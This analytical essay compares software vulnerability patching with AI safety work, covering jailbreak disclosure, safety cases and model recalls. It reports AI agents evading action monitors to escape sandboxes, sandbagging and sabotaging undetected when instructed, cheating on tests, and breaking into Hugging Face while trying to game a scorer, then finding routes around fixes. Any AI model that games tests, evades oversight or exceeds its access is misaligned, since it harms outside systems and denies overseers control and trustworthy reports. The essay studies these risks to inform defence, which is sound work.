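In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

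One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about 6 minutes. A model that can solve harder problems this way has less need to write down the steps a monitor would look for. Newer models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

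If written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors will have to rely more on a model's actions. AISI tested this by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandboxes, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of the runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

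OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told it to, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better, receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in simulations of OpenAI programmers' work.

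OpenAI identified the misbehaviour in the simulations by examining the models' written reasoning, and it also found that Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be because misbehaviour was harder to detect. Other results do not depend on written reasoning. In one test based on actions, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked parts of the test system outside its task in 55% of runs, while Astra never did.

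As models become more capable, monitoring their visible reasoning becomes less effective, even if nobody is trying to defeat it. Developers would have to slow that decline or replace the information they lose. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Jailbreaks are different because a more capable model is not automatically easier to jailbreak, and a developer can add another filter.

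### Safety that depends on limited ability

Risk can also be low because models still lack dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models with harmful aims of their own. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm unnoticed. Anthropic lists as limitations that these capabilities could be stronger than it believes and could change suddenly as models grow.

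METR, which also measures time horizons, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but thought this was mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

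If METR is right, the low risk is poor evidence that safety techniques are keeping pace. If no burglar in town can open a bank's safe, the bank loses no money even when its alarm is broken. Once burglars learn to open safes, the bank depends on the alarm. Similarly, as models became better at acting covertly, safety would depend more on monitoring and training, and monitoring is becoming harder.

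METR's conclusion is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. After reading examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

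### Strain on the testers

Measuring how hard safeguards are to break requires testers with enough time and access. Some testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single connection with other testers, and each tester's use of it is limited. Companies grant access voluntarily, so testers also have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

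Short tests make strong safeguards difficult to measure. Two experts with three working days have about 48 hours between them, so they would report finding nothing whether a safeguard takes 60 hours to break or 600. As safeguards improve, published results would stop showing the improvement unless testing time also grew.

Tests of dangerous abilities are becoming more expensive and riskier to run. One company that builds tests told Axios that a realistic benchmark would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone outside their assigned task and taken action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it could resume most testing only around the start of October.

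Models also distort the results by exploiting weaknesses in the tests. AISI found that every model it checked for this kind of cheating attempted it, often without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so a high score can mean that a model found a shortcut. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in ordinary use.

### Measurements that would give a defence rate

Estimating a growth rate for safeguards would require the same measurement on many models over several years. The best candidate is AISI's measure of how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak, recorded for every major developer's new models in the same few domains. Testers would need the same access and the same definition of success each time. If they find no jailbreak, they should report the hours they spent, so that analysts can treat that figure as a lower bound.

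Testers would also have to attack old safeguards again. Suppose a safeguard takes 7 hours to break in 2025 and its successor takes 7 hours in 2027. If the 2027 testers can break the old safeguard in one hour, the new one is seven times as strong against the same attackers, and the attackers have become seven times as fast. The two 7-hour results alone would not reveal either change. Testers can make this comparison only if developers keep old models and their filters available.

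A second series should record how much time and money an AI attacker needs, since expert hours will mean less as AI takes over this work. FAR.AI plans to test new models as they appear, which could provide part of such a series. It also plans to make its standard tougher over time. That will keep the test useful for ranking current models, but prices will be comparable from year to year only if FAR.AI also keeps running the original version. The test would have to include adaptive attacks to produce any price for the strongest models. The lowest price among sufficiently capable models, including open-weight ones, is the number to track for protection of the public as a whole.

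All these measurements need to be paired with a count of the harmless requests that the safeguards block, because a model that refuses everything is impossible to jailbreak but useless. OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models, but also hinder some legitimate users. Stronger safeguards are clear progress only if they block about the same share of legitimate work as before.

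For monitoring, the equivalent measure is the share of harmful actions that a monitor catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. Researchers could test each new model with both the original monitor and the best current one. Results from the original monitor would show how quickly models are becoming harder to oversee, and results from the current one would show whether better monitors are making up for it.

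## How far the software record applies to AI safety

If jailbreaks are like software vulnerabilities, AI companies should be able to take in reports of them, fix them and deliver the fixes much as software makers do. So far, AI companies are worse than software makers at taking in reports but much faster at delivering fixes. They also disagree about how much a fix achieves.

### Reporting

People who find a flaw in an AI product often have no public channel for reporting it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 96 (36%) had no such channel and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI-related flaws in their policies.

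Companies that build models do better, and only 8% of them had no channel for reports. But among the policies that dealt with AI, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection and only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks, so at most 13 of the 264 companies explicitly invited jailbreak reports. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with records of AI incidents and found that most incidents involved harmful content, while the policies concentrated on technical flaws.

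By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. For jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, both companies make researchers apply to a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. In software, the researcher's right to publish after a fixed period presses the maker to fix the flaw, and makers in the Zero Day Initiative's records typically finish the fix shortly before its deadline. An AI company that can forbid publication indefinitely does not face that pressure.

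Google doubts that jailbreaks can be fixed quickly and relies on the feedback buttons in its products for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a method that works on many requests, and no promise of a reply. If Google is right that repairs take a long time, that is a reason to give companies more time before publication. They should still accept reports, because they can't start a repair until they know about the problem.

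Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is much closer to software practice. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed a date with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of government pressure and not because cyber jailbreaks are more dangerous than those for weapons. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so they are arguing for channels that they would use themselves.)

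*From bugs to bypasses*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, proposes two kinds of programme, which Professional Security lists as Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. Both adapt the National Cyber Security Centre's advice on software flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the paper asks companies to define what counts as a success, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and give each report a unique identifier. It also warns that sorting reports could take a lot of work, as open-source maintainers found in 2026.

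The agencies left open what to do about jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, treats universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than one company's bugs. Software makers have the same problem when many products share a faulty component, and the CERT Coordination Center exists partly to notify every affected maker. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the Center's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that it will work only if AI companies choose to take part.

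### What a shared register would record

Nobody publishes a series of repair times for jailbreaks, so we can't compare them with the roughly 100 days that software makers take to fix a vulnerability. Some repairs happen in private. For example, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary arrangements under which the AI Security Institute helps Anthropic and OpenAI find and fix weaknesses.

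Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house that would publish the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and the time taken to repair them. It would need to record more data to support the other measurements that researchers make for software.

| Entry | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Dates of report, fix and publication | Time to fix |
| Date of the first known misuse | Time to exploit |
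| Number of independent reports | How often people rediscover the same jailbreak |
| Models affected, from all developers | Whether unfixed models remain in use |
| Severity, with the date of the rating | Which jailbreaks matter most |
| Share of attempts blocked after the fix, for the original jailbreak and for new variants | Whether the fix covers more than one jailbreak |
| Change in the share of harmless requests blocked | What the fix costs ordinary users |

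The register would have to leave out the jailbreaks themselves, at least while any capable model remained vulnerable to them.

Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher if it takes attackers further beyond their existing tools, works for more kinds of attack, needs less effort to use and is easier to find out about. Each rating needs a date because a jailbreak's score can fall as other tools improve. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. This would have been severe when the flaw became public in December 2021, but would now score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

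Anthropic has an interest in measuring severity this way. It proposed the scale after the US government forced one of its models offline over a jailbreak that, in Anthropic's view, gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes similar criteria but would have government agencies assign the ratings. The agencies would also meet developers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

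### Whether a fix covers one jailbreak or many

A developer who fixes one jailbreak may leave many similar ones. *Security Mindset*, an essay by someone who has tested software security since 2000, describes an organisation that had the same flaw every year. After each test, its programmers wrote a more complicated filter against the latest attack instead of fixing the cause. The writer sees the same mistake in any defence that consists of a list of known attacks, because an intelligent attacker looks for one not on the list.

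Those programmers could have fixed the cause, but it is less clear that an AI developer can. A model learns from examples where to draw the line between requests it should refuse and requests it should answer. CNAS explains that better examples make that line more accurate but never right everywhere, so some jailbreaks will always exist. CSET adds that flaws in machine-learning systems are often harder to pin down than software flaws because data, rather than a programmer's logic, shape these systems. Anthropic also accepts that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Its severity scale allows for jailbreaks with no near-term fix, which partly supports Google's position.

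The case for broader fixes depends on training filters to recognise a whole family of jailbreaks from a few examples. *Rapid Response* (2024) sets out a good test of this, measuring how often a jailbreak strategy still works after the fix, how often unseen variants of it work, and how many harmless requests the system now refuses. The paper assumes that developers can detect successful jailbreaks afterwards, because they cannot learn from ones they never notice.

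Anthropic has published only part of this information about its best-known repair. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in over 99% of cases, a new filter blocks the jailbreak that led to the government's action. It also acknowledges that the filter flags more harmless programming requests, without saying how many. It gives no figure for variants, so there is no evidence of how well the repair works beyond that one jailbreak.

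CNAS gives evidence that broader defences can work for a time. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts against one of its defences. The next month, the AI Security Institute published a stronger automated attack, and its testers again needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks of leading models.

Anthropic also sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter then unlocks only requests in this safety margin, not the dangerous help beyond it. This is the nearest counterpart to memory-safe languages, because it limits the harm from jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. But a wider margin blocks more legitimate work, whereas software patches don't usually take away part of what users can do. The wrongly blocked requests can also accumulate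 as a company adds fixes. If each new filter wrongly blocked another 0.1% of harmless requests, the system would block about 5% of them after 50 fixes.

Developers can recover some of this lost usefulness. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update made the system switch to a weaker model about 85% less often in response to biology questions. Anthropic intended the update to reduce false alarms, so the drop suggests that the first version had blocked far more than necessary.

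AI developers also have less time to reduce a model's flaws through repeated repair. OpenBSD's developers reduced the flaws in old code over seven and a half years, while most of that code stayed in use. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with a stronger model after eight weeks. AI developers can reuse their filters and collections of known jailbreaks, but each new model may have weaknesses that its predecessor lacked. Nobody has measured whether jailbreaks become less common from one model to the next.

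### Rapid patching in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary AI company whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The company pays skilled testers to get past its safeguards and records how long they take. It then estimates how many novices would give up because of the extra time.

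The calculation assumes that safeguards delay an attempt without changing what the model can teach:

*chance of success after t days of work plus the time spent on safeguards = chance of success after t days with no safeguards*

Suppose a novice using an unprotected model has a 10% chance of success after 30 days, and getting past safeguards takes another 60 days. The novice then needs 90 days to reach the same 10% chance. If half of all novices persist for 30 days but only a tenth persist for 90, the safeguards reduce the number who reach that chance by four fifths.

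The company retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. This can greatly increase the time an attack takes. If a universal jailbreak takes seven hours to find and then keeps working, someone who needs 300 answers spends seven hours searching. In the safety case, experts judge that a novice can use at most three answers a day, because other work takes up the rest of the day. At that rate, 300 answers take 100 days. If each jailbreak stops working after a day, the novice needs 100 jailbreaks, which take 700 hours to find.

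Daily retraining helps only if the company notices the jailbreak and the attacker cannot easily adapt it. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing how easily a successful jailbreak can be adapted by giving edited versions of it to other testers after the model is retrained. Attackers who know all their questions in advance could also get around the daily limit by asking them all on the first day.

Under the safety case, the company has one month to respond if its estimate of the risk approaches the limit. It can strengthen its safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, but the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because novices need time to carry out their plans. A one-month response is therefore fast enough in this example, though Clymer and colleagues call the period arbitrary and the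 simulation's inputs highly uncertain.

They also acknowledge that a company probably could not respond in time to harm that takes only a few requests or a few days. This limitation is serious for cyberattacks, since Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from public patches within hours. Rapid patching offers better protection against slow projects such as making a biological weapon.

### Deployment and recall

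AI companies can update a hosted model much faster than most software makers can get a patch installed. They can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic cuts off all users |
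| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new filter |

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model from everyone. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that worldwide access had returned.

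Anthropic's withdrawal took effect for all its users almost at once, while even silent software updates take 27 days to reach half of the affected machines. The new filter was in place 22 days after the model's release, compared with about 100 days for a typical software fix. But this was one urgent case, and the negotiations with the government may have taken longer than the technical work.

A fast recall can also be a mistake. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. According to CNAS, the government had called its source a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and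 that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the recall took very little away from attackers, though Anthropic ran those tests itself.

Central control does not guarantee that every user has the current safeguards. Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and on 30 June it could only promise to restore Fable 5 on their platforms as soon as possible.

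Deploying a fix is much harder for open-weight models than for ordinary software. The owner of a vulnerable server usually wants the patch, because they would be the victim of an attack. But a person who downloads a model to get dangerous help is the potential attacker, and has good reason to keep the old version. Among such people, models without safeguards won't become rarer over time, as vulnerable servers do. Since open-weight models match the abilities of closed ones within months, even a perfect system for updating hosted models would only delay some kinds of misuse.

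### Whether safety research can speed up as much

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which could speed up work on both capabilities and safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that capabilities may gain more, because safety is harder to measure. An AI system can try many ways to raise a score on a programming test and keep whatever works. It is much harder to score whether a model has harmful aims, especially if the model hides its misbehaviour.

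Attack and repair in software differ in a similar way. Running an exploit shows whether it works, but a patch can pass every available test and still be wrong. This may be one reason AI systems reached expert precision in finding flaws before they reached it in patching.

Chan and colleagues list several ways automation could make oversight easier. AI systems leave detailed logs of their work, and companies can monitor them constantly, which human employees would not accept. AI could also help build better monitoring tools and free human researchers to check more results. But companies might instead use the time saved to develop capabilities faster.

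The argument is also weaker for safeguards against misuse than for misaligned models. Researchers can measure how many hours a jailbreak takes and how many harmless requests a filter blocks, so AI systems can work on improving those numbers. Researchers have no comparable measure of whether a model would behave well if it believed nobody could stop it.

Chan and colleagues found little evidence on whether AI increases the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams. They recommend that companies test AI systems separately on safety research and capabilities research, and survey the staff who do each. Controlled trials would be more informative but take much more work.

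### The same tools for defenders

Defenders can use AI too, and the developer of a new model can use it before anyone else. Software companies have searched their own code this way, and AI developers have searched for jailbreaks of their own models. AI developers can also move staff to work on safeguards. Anthropic doubled the staff working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before its release by transferring people from other teams.

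But equal tools help attackers more than defenders, because mistakes do more harm to defenders. An attacker whose tool fails 99% of the time needs about 100 attempts for each success, which may be acceptable. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests would block 100,000 of them a day on a service that receives ten million.

Safeguards can also keep software defenders from using AI tools. Professional security testers break into systems with the owners' permission, and their requests look much like criminals' requests. Anthropic tries to block such work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to check who is asking. Its selected partners can use Mythos 5, but a small company's security staff may have to use a weaker model. Criminals can use an open-weight model without approval. Stronger safeguards on a hosted model may therefore reduce misuse of that model but slow the repair of other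 software.

### When the model is the attacker

Unlike a jailbreak, an attack by a misaligned model would not require a person who wants to misuse the model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code.

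The agents attacked Hugging Face without any human telling them to, while trying to pass a difficult cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Most had already found a way to produce the required answers by cheating, and were trying to get the scoring system to accept those answers.

Unlike software flaws, these agents looked for ways around the fixes. In early July, OpenAI's security team closed the unauthorised routes it knew about and restarted the tests. By 8 July, the agents had found new ways to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

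Ordinary software security still mattered, because the agents got in through vulnerabilities in ordinary programs. Some were zero-days, but at OpenAI the agents also took control of a machine through a flaw that had recently become public. Finding and patching software flaws quickly is therefore also a safety technique, since it gives a misaligned model fewer ways to escape.

Unlike software defenders facing human criminals, developers facing a misaligned model can read much of its reasoning, retrain it and switch it off. After the attack, OpenAI locked away the research model that had done most of the damage and paused some of its training of new models. After one of the most serious alerts, it now expects staff to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

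OpenAI also had safeguards that it did not apply to these tests. It found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around the test when they ran with the instructions and controls of its public ChatGPT service. It estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. The monitoring also depends on models continuing to write down their plans, and the AI Security Institute has found that this protection is weakening.

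### Failures that people notice and survive

Patching has improved software partly because most failures are survivable. *Security Mindset* mentions TJX, whose share price soon recovered after one of the largest data breaches in history. The software industry also needed many examples of some flaws before it understood how to prevent them. *Security Mindset* argues that AI researchers may not get many examples of a powerful model pursuing harmful aims, because the first serious one could be fatal.

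The Hugging Face attack weakens this argument somewhat. It was serious and unplanned, yet everyone survived it, and the investigators could study the agents' reasoning in detail. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their own models had broken into real systems during testing. So researchers already have several cases to learn from.

But OpenAI was slow to notice the attack, even though the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

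| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent communicating without permission and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they decide not to stop the test |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak without OpenAI's knowledge |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its data |
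| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible |

A model that was better at hiding could have gone undetected for longer. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

After noticing a failure, developers also need to repair its cause. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, which may have made them more likely to do so in the test. It says it has fixed the vast majority of the faults of this kind that it has observed, but that some are still missed as training tasks and models become more complex. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to check whether a developer's planned repairs would reliably remove the cause. A full investigation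 could take weeks or months, which is long for a company that releases a stronger model every few months.

Whether patching can work against misaligned models depends on whether serious failures follow smaller ones with the same cause. If they do, developers can learn from the smaller failures, as software makers have. If a model instead behaves well until it can do something irreversible, a long record of successful repairs is little evidence that developers can prevent the most important failure. The history of software cannot show which of these will happen, because ordinary programs do not behave well in order to cause harm later.

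### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from software | Does it apply to AI safety? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Give outsiders a safe way to report flaws | Applies | Outside testers keep finding jailbreaks that developers missed |
| Publish dated records of flaws and repairs | Applies | Without them, nobody can tell whether repair is getting faster |
| Limit what an intruder can reach | Applies | Isolation and restricted access also limit a misaligned model |
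| Publish after a fixed period of silence | Applies in part | A deadline encourages repair, but details remain dangerous while other models are vulnerable |
| Repair flaws faster than attackers can use them | Applies in part | Daily retraining can disrupt a project that takes months, but not an attack that takes hours |
| Remove a whole class of flaws at once | Applies in part | Broad filters stop many jailbreaks, but none can rule out a class, and they block legitimate work |
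| Keep repairing, and old flaws slowly run out | Applies in part | Filters and known examples carry over, but each new model may bring new weaknesses |
| Learn from attacks that succeed | Applies in part | Misuse and small incidents provide lessons, but an irreversible failure would not |
| Expect installation to take weeks or months | Does not apply to hosted models | The developer can update or withdraw the model for everyone at once |
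| Expect most users to install the patch eventually | Does not apply to open-weight models | People who want dangerous help have no reason to update |
| Treat the flaw and the attacker as separate | Does not apply to misaligned models | The model can look for a way around each repair |
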